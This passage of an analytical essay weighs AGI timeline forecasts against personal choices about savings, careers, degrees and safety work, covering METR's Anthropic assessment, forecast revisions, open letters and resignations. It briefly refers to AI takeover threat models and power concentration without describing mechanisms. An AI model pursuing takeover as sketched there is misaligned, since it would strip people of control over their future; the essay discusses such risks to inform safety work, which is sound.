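A one-point rise is also much smaller than the rise in Maresca's first model, where thirty-year rates go up by five to seven points when λ goes from 0 to 1. Most savers evidently aren't rushing to secure a share of future AI labour. Interest rates are otherwise weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because economists disagree about whether expecting it should raise or lower rates. Someone with short timelines doesn't have to abandon them because long-term rates are low, but can't cite the recent rise as support either.

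### Shares, pensions and loans

Shares in AI companies look like natural insurance for people who fear losing their jobs to AI, since the shares should do well in the same worlds where the jobs disappear. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy them for this reason. Ordinary investors can't buy into privately held AI capital, so they bid up the shares they can buy. The insurance is therefore expensive, and some of the high price of AI shares may reflect fear of AI, not optimism about profits. (AI agents generated the whole paper except for its preface, as an experiment in automated research.)

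How well this insurance works depends on the buyer's job. If AI disappoints investors and the shares crash, an accountant will probably still have a job, but an engineer at an AI company could lose theirs at the same time. The insurance could also fail when AI succeeds, if the profits go to a company whose shares the buyer doesn't own or if the government takes control of the industry.

Some people with short timelines buy call options instead, which give them the right to buy a share at a set price before a set date. Suppose a share costs $100, and for $2 someone buys the right to pay $150 for it within two years. If the price reaches $170 in time, the option is worth $20, ten times what it cost. If it gets there a month too late, the option is worth nothing, and the buyer loses the whole $2 despite being right about AI and only slightly wrong about the timing.

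Timing also matters for a pension, because the owner usually can't use the money for decades. Suppose tax relief turns 1 unit into 1.25 in a pension, while an ordinary account leaves it at 1 but allows withdrawals at any time. An owner who needs the money before retirement and can't withdraw it gets nothing from the pension, so the pension is the better choice only if the chance of this is under 20%. The illustrative split gives a 70% chance of AGI within fifteen years. If AGI left the worker without an income in one case out of three, the chance of needing the money early would be 23%, and the ordinary account would be slightly better. But if an employer also doubled the contribution, 1 unit would become 2.5, and the pension would be better as long as that chance was under 60%. Many schemes also allow early withdrawal with a penalty, which strengthens the case for the pension.

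Borrowing is the opposite bet, and a commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, a discussion of Chow and colleagues' argument, mentioned it as a way to profit from short timelines if market interest rates are too low. A homeowner with a large fixed-rate mortgage does well if incomes and interest rates soar. But if the homeowner's wages disappear before then, the bank can still take the house. Borrowing because of AI makes most sense for the people who least need to borrow, those who could repay the loan without a salary.

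### Earning while the jobs last

All this assumes the person has money to save, which for most people depends on their job. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their research on AI and American employment. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. One plausible reason is that junior staff do more of the routine tasks that AI handles well. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may also have played a part.

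This evidence is more worrying for people who are starting out than for those already established. A 23-year-old programmer may struggle to get a first job and start saving, while a 50-year-old programmer still draws a full salary and has had decades to save. The older worker could save more in the good years that remain, but the younger one may have to choose between a job that pays well now and one that pays more later.

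Suppose job A pays $60,000 a year throughout. Job B, which includes training, pays $40,000 a year for five years and $80,000 a year after that. Job B falls $100,000 behind by the end of year five and catches up by the end of year ten. If all pay stops when AGI arrives, the illustrative split gives a 53% chance that job B never catches up. But if AGI doesn't arrive during a thirty-year career, job B ends up $400,000 ahead. If the late world is counted as a full thirty-year career, job B's total pay is about $106,000 higher on average, even though job A is more likely to come out ahead.

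The extra money from job A would be there when the person needed it most, after their wages had stopped and they had only savings to live on. But job A would be the better choice only if a dollar did more than eight times as much good then as over an ordinary career. That could be true for someone who would otherwise lose their home, but probably not for someone whose parents could take them in.

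## The case against acting on the forecasts, and how the forecasts have fared

Most of the choices discussed so far, including whether to take the better-paid job now, depend on how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Some sceptics think nobody's forecast is good enough to plan a life around. They argue that AI does much worse at real work than in tests, that employers adopt new technology slowly, and that people who predict AGI keep changing the date.

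### Tests and real work

Many forecasts start from METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, such as 80% of the time. The 80% time horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If it keeps doubling every few months, AI will soon complete tasks that take people months.

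However, a long task in a test may be easier than a short one at work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a blog post from May 2025, explains that METR combined three sets of tests, including one of 66 small programming steps that take a person up to thirty seconds and another of problems that experts work on for eight hours. The post concludes that the resulting trend is of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. Test scores have misled people before. By 2018, language models beat humans at a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

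Naam compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers setting vague or impossible tasks. Estimates from test scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR expected some gap, because an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers it timed, but these gaps are much larger.

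Even so, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubled every four months, AI would close the gap in 20 months. The growth rate therefore matters more than the gap. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes a little over seven doublings. That would take about two years and five months if each doubling took four months, but more than seven years if each took a year.

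Naam's more important claim is that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than on tests. It is also his less certain claim, because the evidence comes from one company and the comparison he stresses covers only June to October. Staff may also give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Even AI that often fails can speed up research if its mistakes are quick to spot. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

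Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 what was holding AI agents back, he replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, cites the interview to support its own slower forecast. But coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so his remark is weak evidence about what they can do now.

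### Slow adoption

Even very capable AI might take a long time to change most people's lives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay between the invention of an AI method and its widespread use, because firms first have to build reliable products and then change how people work.

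The first AI agents for consumers fit this pattern. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Perplexity and OpenAI struggled to win users for their web browsers with built-in agents. Selling Walmart goods inside ChatGPT also produced disappointing results. Walmart did better with an assistant in its own app, which about half of the app's users had tried. Observer thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, its effects would take more than a decade to work through companies and other institutions.

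This is good news for the accountant with a mortgage, but it is less reassuring about an AI takeover. An AI company can use its models to speed up its own research without waiting for Walmart or anyone else to adopt them, and Christiano's warning is mainly about what happens inside such companies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that scenario on separate grounds, because they doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI system much power over the world. Someone convinced only by their point about adoption has reason to worry less about their salary, but little reason to worry less about a takeover.

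### Dates that moved

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a longstanding critic of claims about AI, called AI 2027 a work of fiction. At the start of 2026, events seemed to support him. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article from January, reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their date for AI that programs by itself from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence around 2034. In February they estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in AI 2027.

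Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in the same article, said many other people had moved their dates back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. Critics of technology executives also cite Elon Musk, who has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015.

Musk missed the deadlines he had promised, which is different from changing a forecast before its date arrives. Kokotajlo also said the group's dates were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, because 2027 was only the most likely year.

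One Anthropic prediction comes closer to a real test. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this meant AI that at least matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The post's author was sceptical. AI has since become very good at mathematics, and an Anthropic mathematician claims to have used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. But according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. Anthropic will probably miss its date, though perhaps not by much.

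Sceptics sometimes ask forecasters to bet. When Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered to pay him $3,000 if it happened, in return for $1,000 if it didn't. At 25% this bet is fair, since 0.25 × $3,000 equals 0.75 × $1,000. But the commenter wanted the result to depend on whether employment in knowledge work was collapsing by the end of 2027. Alexander thinks adoption may lag years behind ability, so he could turn the bet down and still believe his forecast.

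### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the main reason the dates moved forward again. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They examined scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff surveys and records of AI's contributions to research. thezvi quotes them as saying they also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

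Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but gave a wider range for that estimate. Outsiders could not have detected the full speed-up from public models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

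METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, which leaves other kinds of spending as a possible cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growing investment of money and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

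Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave much higher figures, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and wording, and pointed out that people find such things hard to judge accurately.

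But even an accurate answer of 12 could be consistent with a doubling. Suppose half of the time on a research project is spent coding and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, so it goes less than twice as fast.

The report doesn't settle the argument about tests and real work. Anthropic's index favours tasks that a computer can mark, so it could exaggerate real improvement in the way Naam describes. METR gives this as one reason the estimate might be too high. Another is that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

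METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. It saw nothing that would clearly prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. But in a related review, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

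A few weeks later OpenAI published more detailed data of its own, which showed that its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of this difference is real and how much comes from the way each measures progress. Until someone can, it is safer to treat the doubling as a finding about Anthropic than about AI in general.

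### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier twice in 2026, first in April. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, so they cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable AI must be to replace a company's programmers. He had assumed it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but after seeing a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of the shift in his median came from his judgement of how much ability the job needs.

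The second change followed METR's report. thezvi writes that Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress speeding up as it did at only about 4%. The group now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Forecasts on Metaculus may have moved the other way for part of the year. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines*, an unsigned and not very authoritative source, reports that in February Metaculus users' median forecast for AGI was 2031, with a one-in-four chance by 2027. In late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032.

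| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (January) | Mid-2028 (April) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 (January) | Mid-2030 (April) |
| Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 (before METR's report) | 2027 (November) |
| Metaculus users, AGI | 2031 (February) | October 2032 (July) |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates for AGI. The median forecast was 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. These forecasts use a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption,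 the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The forecasters answered in April and May, so they hadn't seen METR's report.

People who expected slow progress have also made large mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

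Some specialists with much shorter timelines than these researchers also underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

So far, people with short timelines have tended to expect real-world changes too early, while most experts have expected AI to succeed in tests later than it did. Both errors fit Naam's view that AI is less capable at work than its test results suggest, but they also fit the possibility that AI is gaining abilities quickly and employers are slow to use it. Neither record is much evidence about whether AI will soon take over AI research, because no forecast of that has yet proved right or wrong.

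### Three forecasts in two years

In December 2024 Jurkovic's median date for AGI was the end of 2027. By February 2026 it was the end of 2029, and in November 2026 it was the end of 2027 again.

Suppose a student called Clara treats each of these medians as a deadline. She starts a three-year degree in autumn 2024. In December the median is only six months after her graduation date, so she leaves for a junior job at an AI safety organisation. In February 2026 the median is nearly four years away, which is enough time for a degree, and that autumn she starts again from the first year. Two months later the median is only thirteen months away, so she drops out again, with no degree and less than two years of work experience.

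Two of Clara's friends made opposite choices, and both are better off than she is. One ignored all three forecasts, is now in the last year of the same degree and should graduate in summer 2027, before Jurkovic's latest median. The other left for a similar job in December 2024 and still has it, with nearly two years' experience.

Clara's mistake was to react to the date instead of the probability. To see the difference, assume for simplicity that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If the median is m years away, the chance of arrival within t years is:

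P(arrival within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Forecast made in | Median | Years away | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3.0 | 50% |
| February 2026 | End of 2029 | 3.9 | 42% |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 1.1 | 84% |

These percentages come from the formula, and Jurkovic's own would differ. But they show that the odds for a three-year plan hardly changed when the median moved two years later, because more than a year had passed in the meantime, and that the odds doubled when the median moved earlier again.

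By the simpler of the two calculations, the graduate choosing between starting work now and training for five years would train unless the chance of AGI within three years was above 60%. If they accepted these figures, they would start the course in December 2024, continue through the February revision and reconsider only once, in November 2026, with three years of training left.

Good forecasters change their forecasts when surprising news arrives, and the news can push a forecast either way, so Jurkovic's reversals don't by themselves show that he forecasts badly. If he could have predicted in February that he would return to 2027 by November, he should have moved his forecast to 2027 right away. But the reversals do show how far his forecast might move next. Someone who leaves a job because of his November median should expect that median to have moved again, perhaps by years, before they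 have settled into a new job.

### How much probability a choice needs

If forecasts are this unreliable, the natural response is to spread the probability over a wider range of dates. Ord reached the same conclusion from the disagreement among experts. This doesn't mean AGI is unlikely to come soon, because a wider spread can raise or lower the chance of an early arrival, depending on where the median is.

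Doubt about forecasts should make people with late medians more worried about the next three years and people with early medians less worried. Someone might have a median forecast of AGI in ten years and give an 80% chance to its arriving between about five and 19 years from now. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, that implies less than a 1% chance of AGI within three years. If they lose confidence in their forecast and widen the range to between three and 36 years, but keep the same median, the chance rises to 11%. For someone whose median is two years away, the same loss of confidence lowers the chance from 79% to 66%.

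A person who can't decide between the forecasters and the sceptics can also average them. Suppose the forecasters' figure is the 84% in the last row of the table and the sceptics' is 5%. Someone who thinks each side equally likely to be right should use about 45%. Someone who gives the forecasters only a one-in-five chance of being right should still use 21%. To get below 10%, they would have to be about 94% sure that the sceptics were right, and the record of either side hardly justifies that much confidence. (The forecasters' figure also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a person who expects a slowdown should use a lower one.)

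Whether a 45% or 21% chance is enough to justify acting depends on the choice. If acting on short timelines gains G when AGI comes early and loses L when it doesn't, acting is worthwhile when the chance of early arrival is above L/(G + L). The gains and losses below are invented, so someone making a real decision would need to estimate their own.

| Choice | Gain if AGI comes within three years | Loss if it doesn't | Probability needed |
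|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now for a job you would have applied for next year | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Interrupt a degree for a year to work on AI | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Leave the degree for good | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| Empty a pension and spend it | 1 | 19 | 95% |

With these numbers, even the sceptic at 5% should send the application. The person at 21% should also send it and stay on the course, while the person at 45% has reason to interrupt the course but not to abandon it. Someone who trusts the forecasters completely might leave the course for good, but should still keep the pension.

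## Whether one person's effort counts for more when time is short

These thresholds depend on how much good a person could do if AGI comes early, and some people think it is almost none. One reader of Jurkovic's 2024 advice asked why Jurkovic felt he had any agency. The reader suggested that with AGI three years away, the outcome was surely settled. If it wasn't, one person could shift it by at most 0.1%, which seemed meaningless when the only possibilities were extinction and survival.

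If the 0.1% means lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives in expectation. Extinction either happens or doesn't, but so does death in a car crash, and people still wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly end safely. If anything, the reader's figure is far too high, since a thousand people who each lowered the risk by that much would remove a risk of 100%. Most people could expect to do much less, and whether that is worth doing depends on what else they could do with their time.

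It is harder to show that the outcome isn't settled. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody can now change what happens if AGI arrives within three years. Effort aimed at such an early arrival would then do a fifth as much good, in expectation, as it would if the outcome could certainly still be changed. This might be a good reason to aim at later dates, but not to give up. Someone who is certain that the outcome of an early arrival is settled should train for a later one.

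Jurkovic replied that the outcome was still open. Many areas of research could use more people, policy work could absorb many more, and advocacy was only starting. He accepted that if AGI was close, the problem might be less tractable, meaning that the same amount of extra work would achieve less. But he thought the problem would also be more neglected, because each newcomer would add proportionally more to the total effort.

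### The parts of leverage

Whether Jurkovic's trade-off favours early dates depends on the sizes of the two effects. A simple way to compare them is to treat leverage as a product:

leverage = S × T × C × D

S is the proportion by which one person increases the total work done before AGI arrives. T is how much good a given proportional increase could do. C is the fraction of the person's work that nobody else would have done, and D is the chance that people in power act on it.

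S, one person's share of the field's total work, is usually larger when time is short, because the field has had less time to grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which overlaps with AI safety, at 10–25% a year. If the safety field has 1,000 people and grows by 20% a year, it would do 3,640 person-years of work in three years and about 26,000 in ten. Someone who starts today would contribute three person-years (about 0.08%) in the first case or ten (about 0.04%) in the second, before subtracting any time spent learning the job.

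| Time before a newcomer is useful | Share of the work if AGI comes in 3 years | Share of the work if AGI comes in 10 years | Early share divided by later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082% | 0.039% | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 0.055% | 0.035% | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 0.027% | 0.031% | 0.9 |

The last column doesn't depend on the field's size. It shows that neglectedness alone makes an experienced person's effort count about twice as much in the early world, but someone who needs two years to learn the work has no such advantage. The early advantage would be larger if the field grew faster.

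The effect on T is less clear. Some research has to be done in stages, so a second team can't start a later stage until the first team has finished the earlier ones. New organisations and laws also take time. But the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher if AGI comes soon, so there is more risk to remove.

C is probably higher in the early world too. If AGI takes until 2035, governments and philanthropists will have had years to notice the danger and start spending on it, and much of the work may get done whether or not any particular person helps. C also depends on the type of job. If a company has fifty good applicants for one safety post, the person it hires adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's, regardless of when AGI arrives.

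Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies. Forethought expects their influence to shrink if governments take over AI projects or if China takes the lead, both of which become more likely over time. But an official who hears good advice only a month before it is needed may be unable to act on it.

### Why later dates may offer more

People often argue that the earliest possible dates for AGI deserve the most attention because work on them is more neglected and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought thinks this leaves out how much the future would be worth if people prevented a takeover. Suppose everyone survives an early AGI, but twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Preventing the takeover would still have been worthwhile, but less so than if a freer society had followed.

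The value of work against a takeover is therefore the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of the future if no takeover happens. Forethought estimates that expected value from the chance of reaching a future close to the best possible. One contributor gave the figures below for scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 or 2035. Each probability assumes no takeover and a good outcome in each row above it.

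| What has to go well | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% |
| No other great catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 |

By these figures, the future would be worth about 1.3 times as much if automation came in 2035 as it would if automation came in 2027. A second contributor's figures give a ratio of about 1.5. A researcher who could lower the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to lower it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each scenario is.

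The ratios are close, but the underlying estimates differ: the second contributor's product for 2027 was 0.044, about a fifth of the first's. The first called several of their inputs illegible guesses, and both admit that the same exercise on another day could have put 2027 ahead. More usefully, they argue that a person's leverage depends on whether other people solve the remaining problems.

Forethought concludes that the best date to aim at depends on what a person has to offer:

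- Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on the early scenario, because they can reduce the risk of takeover by enough to make up for the less valuable future.
- Funders should look nearer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is little time to start organisations or train people.
- People who want to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups, should tentatively look to around 2045. Their work pays off only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines.

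Forethought published this in January 2026, nearly two years before the end of 2027. About one year now remains, so even an experienced person has much less time to achieve anything by then.

### How much more the early world has to count

When the graduate compared starting work now with training for five years, an hour of effort counted equally in every world. If it counts k times as much in the early world, starting now is worth:

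0.3 × 10k + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 3k + 7

Training is still worth 17.5, because the graduate is still in training when AGI arrives in the early world. Starting now is therefore better only if k is more than 3.5. If p is the probability of the early world, the general rule is:

break-even k = 1.5 × (1 − p) ÷ p

The values are lower in the more careful version of the example, in which the benefit of training builds up over several years and AGI can arrive during the course.

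| Chance of the early world | Break-even k, simple version | Break-even k, careful version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The calculation of shares gave a person who could be useful immediately an advantage of 2.1. Dividing this by 1.3 to 1.5, to allow for a less valuable future, leaves about 1.4 to 1.6. In either version, that isn't enough to justify starting now if the early world has a 30% chance. The graduate would need another reason to think effort counts for more when time is short, such as unusually good access to officials who are about to make a decision.

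The case for urgency would also be stronger if one person's effort counted for less in the late world, when many more people may be working on AI. Suppose effort counts a third as much there as in the middle world. In the simple version, starting now is then worth 3k + 5 and training is worth 12.5, so the break-even value of k falls from 3.5 to 2.5.

None of these values of k has been measured, so someone who wants to drop everything could easily talk themselves into a k of 5, and someone who wants to stay at university could argue for 0.5. It helps to look at what individuals have achieved.

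### What the employees' letter achieved

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, had more than 1,100 signatories at launch and 1,224 by the next day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, calls it the most important open letter in years. The statement asks for the tools to slow AI down but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing on when a slowdown would be needed or how bad the risks are. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

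Someone who compared the letter's signatories with staff numbers on LinkedIn found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Senior staff were more likely to sign, and some of those who didn't may not have heard of the letter.

The letter showed that staff at rival companies shared a worry and would say so under their own names, which makes the worry harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. It may also have made the next person more willing to speak. After reading it, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of how well things would go, but he said he was also responding to other evidence from the previous two months. thezvi also became more hopeful, partly because the letter might change things and partly because so many people were willing to sign it. If the signatories were already worried, their worry was good news but not an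 effect of the letter.

The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, which had become public shortly before. Much of what followed might have happened without the letter. In October, thezvi's *The Curve Bends You* still described the government as getting in the way of efforts to pace AI development. By early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, with five elements for a law, and OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company. The letter may have helped, but Amodei presumably signed it because he already wanted measures like these.

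An ordinary engineer's signature probably made little difference, since a letter with 1,223 names would have had nearly the same effect as one with 1,224. Signing still made sense for anyone who agreed with the request, because it took only a few minutes. A well-known scientist's signature may have had as much influence as hundreds of others. The people who found wording that employees of several rival companies would accept probably mattered most, since there might have been no letter without them.

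Nate Soares thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024, but too soft. He objected to the opening, which says only that a good future "is not guaranteed", even though some experts think AI has a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. The public would have learned more about what some signatories believed from a stronger letter, but fewer people would have signed it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

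In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned in an announcement that went viral that AI could kill everyone. He left before his shares in the company had vested, according to NDTV, so people had less reason to suspect him of promoting the company for money.

Public interest in AI rose sharply around that time. The pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports that the importance voters attached to AI grew as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Soares, who says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up speaking to about six. They asked him basic questions, such as how much time was left.

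thezvi calls this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. In a cascade, one person can set off a much larger change, but only if many others are already close to speaking. The Hugging Face incident had prepared the audience. Representative Greg Casar had already taken the risk of extinction seriously after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Amodei's public call for a slowdown also came within days of the resignation, so the polls can't show how much of the change was due to Coxon. thezvi credits the new mood to the incident, Coxon and other events together.

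If Coxon had stayed silent, somebody else might have set off a similar reaction a month or two later. Bringing the reaction forward by a month would matter more on a short timeline. A month is a twelfth of the remaining time if the point of no return is a year away, but less than a hundredth if it is ten years away. This is one of the better reasons to think public action has a high k.

But Coxon is a poor guide to what the next person can expect. People remember him because his announcement spread, and most announcements don't. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google soon afterwards because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. A later resignation surprises the public less than an early one. Most people also don't work at an AI company, so they can't resign from one.

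### Whether worried employees should quit

Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* opposes the view that every worried employee should do as Coxon did. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under the definition thezvi quotes, employees must quit whether they work on making AI more capable or on making it safe, even if they think their company is morally better than its rivals.

Alexander's fallback, in case there is no global pause, is Plan C, which Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes in four steps:

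1. Companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent and dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

The plan needs some people who care about safety to stay at those companies. Alexander thinks a really good version of it would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, one of his critics, thinks it's wild to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

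thezvi accepts that Plan C would suffer if SURA were carried out in full, but thinks it is unclear whether a little more of it would help or harm. An individual employee should consider the effect of one more resignation, since nobody controls what all the others do.

That effect depends on the job. O'Callahan's team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. If Google took three months to find an equally good engineer, it would lose three months of one engineer's work, so most of the benefit of his leaving would have to come from publicity or from what he did next. A safety researcher who leaves may do lasting harm if the company hires somebody less willing to object. But if managers already ignore the researcher's objections, leaving does little harm.

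Employees who stay can find it hard to speak. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, recently published interviews about extinction risk, and most of the speakers were former employees. thezvi attributes this mainly to pressure from company culture, and sometimes to a lack of permission. Employees also can't always choose to stay. In October, thezvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had fired three safety employees.

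Vitalik has a broader objection to Plan C, though he holds it with only medium confidence. If one company is right to race because it considers itself the most responsible, so is every company that thinks the same of itself, and then they all go faster. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree.

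An employee has options besides resigning and helping the company race. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* kept their jobs, and staff can argue internally for the temporary pause that Irving describes. Irving thinks Alexander's essay targets a much weaker version of a unilateral pause.

The case for quitting is strongest for someone whose work mainly makes AI more capable and who has something new to tell the public, and weakest for a safety lead whose advice executives follow. A short timeline makes the safety lead's position more valuable, because an employee who leaves now probably couldn't get back in before the important decisions are made.

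### When hurried action does harm

k measures how much more good an hour of work does, but hurried work can also do harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the graduate who starts now will do as much harm as they would otherwise have done good. The expected value of starting now falls to 60% of what it was, or 0.6 × (3k + 7). Starting now then beats training only if k is more than 7.4, over twice the original threshold. If taking advice from experienced people first lowered the chance of harm to 5%, k would only need to be more than about 4.1.

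Someone who joins a leading company to make AI safer may do harm by improving its products and so speeding AI up. If this brings AGI forward by a day, a safety field of 1,000 people loses 1,000 working days, or about four person-years of work. By the same arithmetic, a campaigner who delays AGI by a day gives the field about four more person-years.

Campaigners can also damage credibility that others need. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a movement that small, one person's conduct can affect how the public sees everyone else. In April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. The group condemned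 the attack and all forms of violence.

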